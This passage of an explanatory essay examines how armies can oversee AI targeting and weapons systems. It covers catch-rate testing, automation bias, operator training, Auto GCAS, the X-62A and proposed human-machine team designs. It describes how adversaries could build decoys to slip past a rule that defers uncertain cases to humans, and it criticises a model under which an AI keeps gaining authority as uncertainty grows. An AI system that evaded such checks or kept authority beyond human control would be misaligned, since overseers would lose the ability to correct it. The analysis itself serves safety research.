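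In a simulator, researchers can randomly assign crews to approve each attack, to have only a veto or to work without the software. They can also run the software alone on the same scenarios. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the best crews all end up with one arrangement. The scenarios also need many errors, because researchers would need more than 90 under each arrangement to distinguish crews that catch 50% of errors from crews that catch 70%. The busy session of the MIT drone experiment included only about nine errors per display. The National Academies call for joint testbeds for people and AI, and for simulated practice with rare and unexpected events, which could supply more of these cases.

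An army can also run the software alongside people doing the real work. The software records its recommendations, but nobody sees them at the time, so its mistakes cannot cause an attack. Investigators later compare the software's answers and the people's with what they have learned about each target. This gives a realistic value for p, but not for d or f, because nobody has had a recommendation to accept or reject.

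Seeded errors measure those more directly. A supervisor puts known mistakes into a reviewer's work, such as a bus marked as a launcher, and counts how many the reviewer catches. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. If a reviewer catches 50 of 100 seeded errors, the true catch rate is probably between 40% and 60%. If the reviewer catches 5 of 10, it could be from about 20% to 80%. Supervisors should include correct recommendations too, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

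If reviewers see many more seeded errors than real ones, they may become more alert than usual, which would make the measured catch rate too high. A seeded target that reached a real weapon could also kill someone, so the safest places for seeded errors are simulators and planning systems with no connection to a weapon. In a live planning system, the software would also have to remove each seeded error automatically, whatever the reviewer decided.

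Operational logs record how operators behave under the stress of real missions, which simulators lack. They can show that reviewers have started approving requests in two seconds, or that one unit refuses far more than another. But mistaken refusals are harder to detect than mistaken approvals. Investigators may learn from the wreckage that an attack was wrong, but if an operator refuses to attack a truck and it drives away, they may never learn whether the refusal was right. An independent panel could re-examine a random sample of both approvals and refusals, with more time and evidence than the operator had.

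The army should keep measuring after it changes a role. In an earlier example, an update cut a drone's error rate from 10% to 1%, and the operator's catch rate fell to 40%. With the other figures unchanged, review would then prevent 0.04 units of harm per request and cause 0.15, so the army might remove it. If snow later raised the error rate to 10% again, review would prevent 0.40 units per request, but the army would no longer have a reviewer. A panel that examined 50 random requests would find about five wrong ones instead of the usual one or none. But it would find them only after the attacks, so the army should restore review as soon as conditions leave the range it has tested.

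### Can an army learn from errors it rarely sees?

The most serious errors may be too rare to measure by testing. Suppose software marks a school as a target once in 10,000 recommendations. An army that tested 1,000 recommendations would probably see no such error. It would need to test about 30,000 and find none to be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in 10,000.

Seeded errors partly solve the problem, because the army can plant 100 schools marked as targets and count how many the reviewers catch. It still has to guess how often the software will mistakenly mark a school. If that rate is one in 10,000, and the careful reviewer's other figures apply, a review solely to catch these errors is worthwhile only if striking a school is at least 3,000 times as bad as missing a target. Many people would say that it is. The decision then depends on a moral judgement and an uncertain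 error rate, and measuring the reviewer more accurately will not change it much.

War also differs from any test. Crews in a simulator know that nobody will die, and the DASH software was never used in a real storm. An army can reduce this problem by putting prototypes into realistic exercises, as Ryseff recommends, and by relying on test results only in similar conditions. But people who want a human check in every case are also assuming a catch rate in war, usually without having measured one anywhere.

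Enemies are harder to deal with than snow because they can adapt to how the system works. An enemy who learns that software sends uncertain cases to a person can build decoys that the software will confidently mistake for real targets. None of those decoys would reach an analyst, and the army's old error rate would no longer apply. The army would discover the trick sooner if it sent a random share of confident cases to a person, or if it had testers act as an enemy and try to defeat the rule. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites research on deferral under deliberate attack, in changing conditions and with limits on each expert's workload. Even with these checks, an army may discover a new deception only after it has struck the wrong target, which is a good reason to keep a person on decisions where one such mistake would be intolerable.

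### Who decides what a wrongful strike costs?

No experiment can determine how many missed launchers are as bad as one dead family, so someone has to choose W and M. As Santoro argued in the Modern War Institute article discussed earlier, leaders should make that choice in advance.

A force that refuses to put figures on the trade-off between speed and mistakes still makes that trade-off. If it gives reviewers 20 seconds per target, it has decided that faster attacks are worth the mistakes a longer check would have caught. Writing the figures down lets lawyers and elected officials object to them. It also makes it easier to see that civilians near the target, who are most at risk, usually have no part in the choice.

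Officials need not agree on exactly how much worse a wrongful strike is than a missed one. With the numbers used earlier, the careful reviewer does more good than harm if a wrongful strike is at least three times as bad. Few people would choose a lower ratio, so officials could agree on the review while disagreeing about the ratio. Their disagreement would matter more for the inattentive reviewer, for whom the threshold is 22 times.

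Assigning a number to the harm of a wrongful strike can also give the false impression that enough military success would justify one. The law of war forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, whatever the military advantage. An army can properly use these figures to choose between lawful procedures, all of which will sometimes fail, but not to excuse an unlawful attack.

### Must a person decide anyway?

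Some critics would object even if an army had perfect measurements. They hold that certain decisions belong to people whatever the error rate.

One reason is dignity. On this view, anyone a weapon may kill is owed a decision by another human being, who can understand what a death means and choose to hold fire. Ramos writes that computers strip people of their distinguishing features and reduce them to patterns of pixels, and that "AI computes; it does not judge." Whoever chooses an artillery target can consider who is there, which is an answer to defenders of automation who might object that artillery crews never see the people they kill either. The objection is stronger against a hurried approval, because an officer who spends a few seconds confirming that a target is male has hardly recognised him as a person. The argument from dignity therefore requires a real decision, and an army would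 have to measure what its reviewers do to know whether they are making one.

Another reason is that a person can take responsibility for a decision and software cannot. When his men shot two fellow Rangers, Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. Santoro would hold designers, buyers and testers responsible according to their fault, but they may all have acted carefully and still produced a system that killed the wrong person. A careful officer can also kill the wrong person through an honest mistake, but because the officer decided on that particular attack, he or she can explain the decision to the victims' families and answer for it. Some lawyers would add that the duties of distinction and proportionality require a human judgement.

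Suppose strikes that a person approves kill 12 civilians by mistake in a year, and the same number of strikes by software alone would kill eight. Someone who cares only about results would choose the software. A critic may answer that the army owes all of its potential victims a human decision, even if four more people die. But those four people also have a claim. More data would make the figures more certain, but it would not settle the disagreement.

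The positions are compatible in many cases. An army can first reserve some decisions for people, such as any attack that targets a person, and then measure which reviewers, displays and time limits lead to the best decisions. In the earlier table, reserving the decision for a person rules out attacking on every recommendation without review. The army does not have to use the inattentive reviewer, because it can still choose not to attack.

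Holding fire is a poor answer when it also leads to innocent deaths. If a launcher is about to fire on a town, and human reviewers are slower and less accurate than the software, insisting on a human decision may kill people in the town as well as people near the launcher. Those who defend requiring a human decision have to say whether they would still require one in this case, where doing so does the most harm.

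## How should operators be trained?

Anyone who supervises a military AI system must be able to predict where it is likely to fail, notice when it is failing, take over its work, and refuse its advice under pressure. A person may have one of these abilities without the others. An analyst can know that the software mistakes logging trucks for rocket launchers and still not notice when it does so. An air-defence operator can recognise a false alarm and fire anyway because a senior officer is demanding a decision. The experiments described here mostly tested whether people noticed failures or refused wrong advice, and none reproduced the pressure of combat.

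### Teaching people about their own errors

The cheapest method is a lesson on automation bias. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka tested such a lesson on 144 students who flew a simulated aircraft alone or in pairs. An automated aid alerted them when they passed a point on the map or when a gauge reached its red zone. It missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. All the students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always correct.

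One group of students was told that they could check the aid's instructions, and a second group was told that they must. A third group was also taught about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. The third group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.31 for the second group and 3.84 for the first. Telling students that they must check made no detectable difference by itself, and neither did adding a second crew member or displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction. None of these measures, including the training about errors, reduced the number of events that students overlooked when the aid was silent.

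The lesson was therefore worth giving, but the students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the same screen.

Another experiment in Skitka's report suggests why a lecture does so little to reduce omissions. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students working without one missed 0.18. Yet those with the aid already underestimated it, judging it about 81% reliable at announcing events when it was 94% reliable. An instructor who only tells a crew to trust the software less may therefore not get them to look for what it misses.

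### Practice in which the system really fails

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared warning people that an aid can fail with also letting them experience its failures. They taught 24 engineering students to run the life support of a simulated spacecraft with an aid that raised alarms for faults and diagnosed them. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During an hour of practice, the aid correctly detected all ten faults for half of the students. For the other half, it missed two of the ten, and the experimenter told them how well they had detected faults.

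The test lasted 100 minutes. The aid worked for nine faults and missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in practice. Three faults later, the aid missed another, which 22% of the first group and 18% of the second overlooked. The first group had apparently learned from a single failure during the test. In air defence, the first missed alarm may lead to the loss of a ship, so a navy would do better to let its crews experience one in a simulator.

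The benefit did not extend to other kinds of failure. At the end of the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment, Bahner, Manzey and another colleague had found the reverse. Students who met wrong diagnoses in practice checked later diagnoses more carefully but were no more watchful when the aid was silent. A drone crew that has practised only with buses marked as launchers may therefore be unprepared for launchers that the software misses, so its course needs to include both kinds of error.

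A fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had first looked at every reading they needed to disprove it. These students needed practice in interpreting the readings as well as in finding them.

The researchers excluded one student, leaving 23 people, and the 18% represents only two of them. The gap at the first miss is too large to put down to chance, but the exact rates could differ considerably in another group. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also found that failures affect how people use an aid more than a period of reliable service does.

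The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic. It concludes that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners, that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The spacecraft experiment is consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", because practice with failures greatly reduced one kind of error without eliminating it and left the other kind unchanged.

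### Learning when to rely on the system

Operators cannot check every case equally closely, so they need to know which ones deserve more attention. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) tried to teach this with nine worked examples. Their participants, recruited online, answered questions about short passages with help from a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. For each example, participants answered the question, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, compared two related cases and wrote down a lesson such as "AI is good at soccer".

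After being taught, 50 people answered 15 new questions, either by themselves or by letting the AI answer without seeing what it would say. They scored an average of 58.2 out of 100 for how closely their answers matched the correct ones. Another 50 people, who had no teaching but could see the AI's answer before using it, scored 57.6. The similar scores may hide some benefit from the teaching, since the taught group had less information during the test.

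Half of the taught group wrote accurate lessons, and they scored 62.8, compared with 53.5 for the rest. The lessons may not have caused the higher scores, because more careful people may have both written better lessons and answered more questions correctly. But the difference is a good reason for instructors to read what trainees write down. A trainee who concludes that the software is "good at vehicles", when it is good only at vehicles on open roads, may be more dangerous after the course than before it.

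A later method generates the lessons automatically. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected people's answers with and without an AI's help. Their algorithm found groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group in words, and people learned these rules before starting work. The training raised accuracy by 5.2% when people looked for traffic lights in noisy images. It had no effect on multiple-choice questions, and showing people the recommendations without the training made their results worse.

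The method might suit image analysts better than staff who read intelligence reports. An analyst can see at once that a picture is dark or snowy and apply the rule for such pictures. Staff reading a written report may find it harder to tell which kind of question it raises. An army would first need records of how analysts and software each judged the same images, including how often the analysts followed the software when it was wrong.

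Ryseff would base training less on explicit rules and more on people's ability to recognise patterns in behaviour without conscious reasoning, much as they learn a colleague's habits. He proposes putting prototypes into military exercises early, with limits on how robotic vehicles manoeuvre and how close they come to soldiers on foot. He reports no trial of this proposal.

The organisers of an exercise know where every vehicle is, so they can show a crew all the launchers that both the crew and the software missed. Without this feedback, a crew could work with a prototype for weeks and learn only from mistakes that happened to become obvious.

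### Holding operators accountable

People might check more carefully if they expect to answer for mistakes. A thesis by Wilkins cites a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability improves performance. But imposing accountability made no significant difference in *Automation Bias*, in which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios with automation failures. A later analysis of the same pilots found that those who felt more accountable performed better, though this is weaker evidence because conscientiousness could explain both.

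What operators are accountable for probably matters as well. Commanders give crews a reason to check targets when they review every wrongful engagement, and a reason not to when they review only slow ones. To make accountability useful, instructors would have to score both accuracy and speed, and count a justified decision to wait as a success.

### Practice without the machine

When an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong already. Bainbridge (1983) argued that the operator needs to be more skilled than average because the situation is likely to need unusual actions. When software does the routine work, operators also lose the practice they would get from doing it.

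Crews can recover some of this practice by working regularly with the software's recommendations switched off. An image analyst, for example, might search one video in ten without them. This would also show whether the analyst had begun to copy the software's errors, which is hard to see when the software gives its answers first.

Operators cannot practise some tasks by hand. Hawley (2017) worked with Patriot and other air-defence systems for more than 35 years as a soldier and an Army psychologist. In *Patriot Wars*, he explains that ballistic missile engagements are too complicated and fast for people to control directly. A Patriot crew could still practise identifying radar tracks without the computer's classification, which would help them question a false one. Hawley also warns that simulators rarely prepare people well for extreme situations, where skilled intervention matters most.

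### Why drills did not produce supervisors

Before the 2003 war with Iraq, Patriot crews learned fixed procedures. Instructors judged them on whether they carried out the steps correctly, and those who did could join their unit's operational rotation. Hawley argues that this taught them to run the system but not to supervise it. A supervisor is there to handle cases that do not fit the drills, where the answer is not known in advance. He describes operators trained this way as "brittle", a word engineers also use for software that cannot handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The crew and the computer then tend to fail in the same cases, so the crew add little protection.

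The drills also left gaps in what crews knew about their equipment. A commander ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so one fired and shot down the American F/A-18. Hawley writes that the commander either did not know about the mode or forgot it under stress. An Army board recommended a reprimand, which Hawley thought unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

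He had warned about such problems in a 1992 paper. The Army instead reduced both the training and the experience of its crews.

Hawley proposes that trainees spend much more time on difficult cases and let their trust grow gradually as they learn when the system is reliable. The Army adopted some of this after 2003. It accepted that Patriot could be wrong and added oversight to the decision to fire. Instructors added incidents like those of the war to the training and taught crews how to question the computer's classification of a track.

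By 2017, however, the Army had not lengthened the training substantially. It had mostly added material to old courses, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before becoming fully proficient. Crews still made similar mistakes in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. These are Hawley's observations, and the Army may have made further changes since.

### Commanders, analysts, operators and testers

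Operators are only some of the people whose mistakes can defeat oversight, and each role needs its own exercises.

| Role | What they should practise | What instructors should measure |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Setting limits, confirming which mode the system is in, delaying a strike when evidence is weak | Whether orders have the intended effect and leave staff enough time to check |
| Analyst | Comparing old and new images, tracing where a label came from, searching without the software | Wrong labels caught and unmarked targets found |
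| Operator | Recognising false and missing alarms, refusing advice, taking over | Errors caught, correct advice refused, time needed to take over |
| Tester | Designing failures that crews have not seen, separating software errors from crew errors | Whether a second team finds serious failures that the first team missed |

Commanders should train with their own crews, including in exercises where the correct decision is not to fire, so that they learn to accept the delay that checking causes.

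One exercise for analysts could be based on the school in Minab. The instructor gives them a target file with an old label and a recent photograph, and they have to discover that the site has changed. Instructors should also explain which checks software such as Maven performs, then give analysts a file that the software wrongly passes.

### What are armed forces changing now?

In June 2026 the White House ordered an AI curriculum, due by 3 October, that was meant to teach staff about the limits of AI systems. Such teaching resembles the classroom lesson in Skitka's experiment, so on that evidence it would be a useful start, but staff would still make many errors.

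The job categories and career paths that Defense Secretary Hegseth announced in September could do more to address Hawley's complaint that soldiers move on too soon. They will help only if specialists stay in jobs where they supervise systems and keep practising. The services may reasonably want different courses for boats and aircraft, but if they all measured errors the same way, they could see which courses work.

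Complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for a person's attention, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. A fighter pilot who supervises two drones while flying has to divide attention in this way. A pilot who catches drone failures in a course taught at a desk could still miss them in the air, so the test should include flying.

What operators learn also depends on the roles drones play in training. Ryseff notes that players in wargames often used the Air Force's planned Collaborative Combat Aircraft as decoys and jammers. Pilots who trained only for those missions would have little practice judging targets if the Air Force later armed the aircraft.

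Ukraine has to train new operators while its experienced ones are under attack. A drone school that supplies a frontline brigade cannot keep every trainee for months, so its instructors have to choose what a new operator most needs to learn before the first mission.

### A course for an air-defence crew

The following example of a four-week course combines these methods. It is for a crew of three who supervise a system that classifies radar tracks and requests approval to fire.

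1. In the first week, the crew identify tracks from speed, height, heading and identification replies, without the computer's classification. They also learn what each operating mode does and explain it back to the instructor.
2. In the second week, they work through cases that the system handles well and badly. They judge each track before seeing the system's answer and write down when they would rely on it. The instructor corrects any rule that is wrong or too broad.
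3. In the third week, the system fails without warning. It marks friendly aircraft as missiles, overlooks real missiles, loses identification replies and changes mode. Sometimes the radio link to headquarters fails, or a senior officer presses the crew to fire at a track they doubt.
4. In the fourth week, they take a test made up of new cases.

During the test, the system classifies 1,200 tracks, one every 30 seconds, over ten hours spread across several days. It marks 60 friendly aircraft as missiles, fails to mark 60 real missiles, and marks another 200 missiles correctly. To pass, the crew must catch at least 48 of the 60 errors of each kind and fire in time at 190 or more of the 200 correctly marked missiles.

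The test needs this many errors to be fair. With only ten false alarms and a pass mark of eight, a crew that catches 70% of false alarms on average would pass that part 38% of the time. With 60 false alarms and a pass mark of 48, it would pass about 6% of the time.

The 80% pass mark is also only an example. In the earlier illustration of 41 false alarms in a month of war, a crew that caught 80% of them would still fire at about eight friendly aircraft. If that is unacceptable, the army has to demand a higher score or better software.

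A test with so many errors makes crews unusually alert. The school should therefore add some quiet four-hour watches with a single error in each. One error is too few to grade a crew, but the combined results from 50 crews would show how well the course prepares people for rare errors. Crews who fail any part should practise it again and then be retested on different cases, since repeating the same ones would turn the test into another drill.

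### What training cannot fix

The effects of training may fade. Skitka, Bahner and colleagues, and Mozannar and colleagues (2021) all tested people in the same session as their training, so their results don't show what a crew would remember after three months of working with a reliable system. An army could retest some crews after one month, others after three and others after six, and use the results to schedule refresher training before scores fall below the pass mark.

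Training also goes out of date when the software changes. In 2017, the destroyer USS John McCain collided with an oil tanker, and 10 sailors died. The Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software. *Machine Failing* quotes a Navy review that criticised designers for adding automation without considering operators who were skilled on older equipment. As with the retrained launcher-hunting drone, an update can make a crew's experience misleading, so instructors need to tell crews which old rules no longer apply.

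In wartime there may be no time for a four-week course, but a shorter one may still help. In the spacecraft experiment, meeting two misses in an hour of practice was enough to change what students noticed, although they had already spent a four-hour session learning to find faults by hand. A school with three days should therefore keep the injected failures and cut lectures on how the software was developed. The unit could give its new operators easier work, such as searching for targets without authority to approve attacks, until they had passed the rest of the course.

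The most serious objection is that training cannot fix a badly designed job. Hawley came to doubt that anyone could be "adequately trained" to supervise a nearly autonomous system, because people are poor at staying alert for long periods and then intervening quickly. Patriot's automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence a decision, and practice could not add more, though it could help operators use the ones they had.

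Training can still help, as the experiments with failures show, but an army should not automatically respond to every accident by ordering another course. It can give its most experienced crews the best available training and test them when they are rested. If even they miss too many errors, the problem is probably the task, the display or the time allowed, and the army should change those before it trains anyone else.

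## Which human-machine team designs are considered safe?

No authority has declared any human-machine team design safe for every task. Engineers, researchers and armed forces favour different designs, and they don't all mean the same thing by "safe". They may mean that a design leads to fewer wrongful attacks, that its failures stay small, that people can recover in time, or that someone is accountable for the result.

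A design can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose one army's drones attack the wrong vehicle in ten separate incidents a year. Another army's drones all run the same program and usually make no mistakes, but once a decade a bad update makes them attack 80 wrong vehicles in a single night. The second army averages only eight wrongful attacks a year, but its crews have no chance to learn from the first mistake before the other 79 happen.

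Whether a team can recover from a mistake depends on the action as well as the team's design. An aircraft that pulls up too early can resume its mission, but nobody can undo a missile strike on a bus. Formally assigning a person to oversee a system is not enough to make them answerable for the result. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) warns against systems that suddenly hand a person control without enough time or information to use it. The person then becomes a scapegoat for the designers' mistakes, a position that researchers call a "moral crumple zone".

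### The machine as a last safety stop

Most oversight arrangements rely on a person to catch a machine's mistakes. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) instead uses software to back up the pilot, taking over only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

The Auto GCAS software predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a steep climb and then returns control. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manoeuvre starts at the last moment, and the pilot can override it.

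Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a training flight on which a student passed out during a hard turn in an F-16. His instructor radioed him to recover, but the jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet. It was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when software pulled it up.

The system has to satisfy three rules, in this order:

1. Do no harm. It must not lose control of the aircraft, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger.
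2. Do not interfere. It must let pilots fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions comes last because a system that put it first might pull up whenever a pilot flew low, and pilots might then switch it off.

Testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights, in which the software made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If the tests resembled real flying, the software probably fails in fewer than about one in 560 pull-ups.

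The system's service record is also good. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop it, credits it in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, another developer, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, so the larger one may be more recent. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died by flying into the sea or the ground in the last two months of 2014, when the Air Force had only begun installing the system.

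A count of the aircraft saved by the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) leaves out those it failed to save and the times it took control unnecessarily. The US Air Force Research Laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground, and that such crashes cause 75% of F-16 deaths. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of those deaths. Outsiders would need the number of deaths per flying hour with and without the system to check this.

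The program's history shows why flying hours matter. The Air Force halted it in the 1990s because of a study of earlier crashes. Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the decision in 2003 and found that the study had counted accidents without accounting for hours flown. When he included the hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated.

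The task of Auto GCAS is unusually clear, because almost everyone agrees that a working aircraft should not hit the ground, sensors can measure how close it is, and climbing is usually harmless. Engineers could build a similar safeguard into a weapon, for example by blocking a drone from attacking anything on the no-strike list. But the safeguard would depend on accurate data, and it would not have protected the school in Minab, which American records listed as a military site. In air defence, people can also die because a weapon did not fire.

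### AI flying with a safety pilot aboard

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force has modified so that AI software can fly it while pilots aboard stand ready to take control. In April 2024, the Air Force and DARPA announced that the aircraft had flown mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot in September 2023. The safety pilots could switch off the AI but, according to DARPA, did not need to during the dogfights. Since December 2022, the team had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of software.

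Safety pilots have most of what an overseer needs. They can feel the aircraft move, see the other jet and take control without a radio link. Test pilots also expect new software to fail, unlike drivers who have come to rely on a car that usually steers itself safely.

The flights are weaker evidence that the software is safe without a pilot. Even if nobody had needed to intervene on any of the 21 flights, the true rate of needed interventions could still be as high as one flight in eight. The team also changed the software between flights, so they did not all test the same version. The dogfights tested whether AI could manoeuvre safely near another aircraft, and did not require it to judge whether a target was lawful.

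The main weakness of relying on a safety pilot is that the protection ends when the pilot leaves the aircraft, and armed forces want uncrewed fighters partly so that nobody has to be aboard. Moving the safety pilot to a ground station would remove the physical sense of the aircraft's motion and make every intervention depend on a radio link. A safety pilot is therefore a good way to test an aircraft's AI, but much less useful for overseeing it permanently in war.

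### Defensive weapons within narrow limits

Goalkeeper, a ship's gun made by Thales, can fire at missiles by itself. Van Diggelen and colleagues write that crews use its autonomous mode only in open water against fast incoming missiles. Few other objects there look like a missile, and falling debris is less likely to hurt anyone. A person on watch can turn the mode off, but nobody can judge each shot.

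The researchers call the conditions in which a system behaves acceptably its "moral operational design domain". They suggest that the domain for armed ground robots might include open battlefields but exclude towns, where civilians are more likely to be. There may be no acceptable conditions for using a system both very destructive and very unpredictable, in which case nobody should use it.

Guns of this kind have protected warships for decades, but armed forces have published little that outsiders could use to calculate the guns' error rate. One of the well-known errors happened during the 1991 Gulf War, when the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. A Phalanx gun on a nearby American frigate fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri. Limiting the gun's use to open water was not enough to prevent this, because another friendly ship was in the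 line of fire.

The Patriot system was also defending against missiles when it shot down two allied aircraft in 2003, but many friendly planes were flying in the area. A ship's crew can keep friendly traffic out of a small area of sea more easily than an army can clear the airspace over a war zone.

The design can become unsafe if commanders move a weapon without reconsidering its limits. When the US Army adapted Phalanx to protect bases in Iraq from rockets, it used shells that destroy themselves in the air, because ordinary shells could have fallen on people below. Conditions can also change while the weapon is on. The commander can answer for the result only if they know what is in the area when the crew activates the weapon and have a way to learn when that changes.

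### One trained handler for each system

Some AI systems are too complicated for their users to understand how they work. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that soldiers should treat such a system much as a handler treats a military dog. A handler cannot know what a dog is thinking but learns from long experience what it does well and what might make it misbehave.

Wood proposes bringing handlers in while engineers are still training the AI. They would see the data, watch the system make mistakes and try to trick it. On a mission, an officer could order the handler to use the system, but the handler would have to refuse if the system seemed likely to harm civilians. Afterwards, the handler would help technicians find faults and have some say over retraining.

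He also distinguishes several kinds of trust. For example, one drone may destroy vehicles very reliably without taking account of nearby civilians, while another may attack less often because it holds fire when people are close. The first drone could rank higher on a single reliability score, although a peacekeeping force would have good reason to trust the second more.

Wood's design is a philosophical proposal, and he reports no trial of it. The spacecraft experiment described earlier partly supports it, because students who had experienced an aid failing to raise an alarm noticed later failures of this kind much more often. But that experience did not help them reject a wrong diagnosis. A handler's instincts may likewise be reliable only for familiar failures.

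Wood acknowledges that a faulty program, unlike a frightened dog, can make the same mistake on hundreds of drones at once. Soldiers can also become too attached to machines they are supposed to sacrifice. He cites a soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. He suggests that handlers bond with the program instead, since it would survive if an enemy destroyed the vehicle carrying it.

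Even with that remedy, an update could change the program's behaviour overnight, which does not happen with a dog. Wood's plan to involve handlers in retraining would help them keep up with such changes. The number of handlers needed is a bigger difficulty. An army that assigns a handler to each of 1,000 drones loses much of the labour saving it hoped for, while a handler responsible for 50 copies of a program may know the program well but cannot know what each copy's sensors are picking up.

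When a system has one handler, it is clear whom to question after a mistake. Wood would hold the handler responsible, because anticipating the system's mistakes is part of the job. This is fair only if the handler had a real chance to discover the fault behind the mistake and refuse the mission. If the developer knew about the fault and concealed it, blaming the handler would create the "crumple zone" that van Diggelen and colleagues warn against, where a person takes the blame for a failure they could not control.

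### Separate AI operators beside the warfighters

In *War Elephants*, Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) propose that soldiers direct the weapons while separate AI operators watch how the software behaves. They base this on the ancient Greek king Pyrrhus, who had one person steer each war elephant while soldiers fought from a tower on its back. Two of the three researchers work for a defence contractor and the third for a US Marine Corps laboratory.

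The operators would have several AI models to choose from, with different structures or training data. Feldman and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as one soldier supervising three weapons that all run the same model, so an enemy who learns to fool one can fool them all. They compare this weakness to the siege of Megara in 266 BC, when the defenders drove burning pigs at the attackers' elephants, which had never encountered such a thing and fled.

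Using several models helps most when they make different mistakes. If three models are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority vote will be right about 97% of the time. But if all three learned from the same photographs and make the same mistakes, the majority vote will be right only 90% of the time. An army would therefore need to measure both how accurate each model is and how often they make the same mistakes.

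The enemy may also jam the link between the operators and the weapons. For this case, Feldman and colleagues propose that another AI, trained by observing the human operators, supervise the weapons in their place. They argue that this keeps a human in the loop in spirit, but in practice no human could step in. The supervising AI might also fail in the same unfamiliar situation that confused the weapon.

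The proposal's last safeguard, a simple program with fixed rules, is more convincing. It would withdraw the weapons if many of the models began behaving abnormally or had operated too long without human supervision. Like Auto GCAS, the program would have a narrow job that engineers could test thoroughly.

Feldman and colleagues base their argument for the rest of the design on history and on other kinds of human-machine teamwork, such as chess. They report no trial with soldiers, and they do not show that operators can tell from displays of a neural network's activity that it is about to choose the wrong target. Dividing the work creates another risk, because the soldier may assume that the operator has checked the software while the operator assumes that the soldier has checked the target. A trial would need to count the errors that both miss because each relies on the other.

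Kaushal, Lynch and colleagues (2024) warn in *Leveraging Human–Machine Teaming* that if armed forces come to depend on a small group of specialist AI operators, enemies will have a reason to attack them, perhaps in their living quarters. An army that lost these operators would still have its weapons but few people able to recognise when the software was failing.

### Teams that adapt to each other

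Other researchers want people and AI to learn from each other as they work. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) presents a computer model of such a team. The model tracks the person's expertise, workload and trust in the AI, the AI's competence and authority, and their shared understanding of the situation. The person and the AI give each other explanations and corrections. The AI is supposed to gain authority as trust and shared understanding grow, and lose it when the situation becomes uncertain.

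The model was tested on an imaginary cyberattack against a coastal city's air defences. The attack would disable the defences for an hour but might also cut communications that hospitals use. A human planner and an AI had to judge whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military advantage.

In the simulation, the planner and the AI at first learned from each other, and the plan barely passed the test. Then trust collapsed, the AI lost its authority and the plan began to fail. The plan passed for only 44% of the mission, so Maathuis and Cools concluded that the team should delay, cancel or change the attack. The simulation cannot establish how a real team would behave, because no people took part and the researchers chose the starting figures.

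The model also has a problem with the rule that is supposed to take authority away from the AI. With the researchers' settings, it is:

change in authority = 0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared understanding − 0.25 × uncertainty

At the start, trust is 0.40, shared understanding is 0.25 and uncertainty is 0.35. The result is 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18, so the AI gains authority. If uncertainty jumped to 1 and nothing else changed, the result would be about 0.02, and the AI would still gain authority. Under this rule, the AI loses authority only after trust or shared understanding has fallen. A planner who trusted the AI too much could therefore leave it in charge when conditions had become dangerous.

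The military advantage calculated by the model also depends partly on how much authority the AI has. When the AI lost authority, the calculated advantage fell, even though disabling the air defences would have been just as useful. Maathuis and Cools could reply that a team with less automation might carry out the attack less effectively, but they would need data from real teams to estimate how much less.

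Maathuis and Cools cite an experiment in which structured co-learning helped people understand a robot during simulated search and rescue, but this better understanding did not necessarily improve the team's performance.

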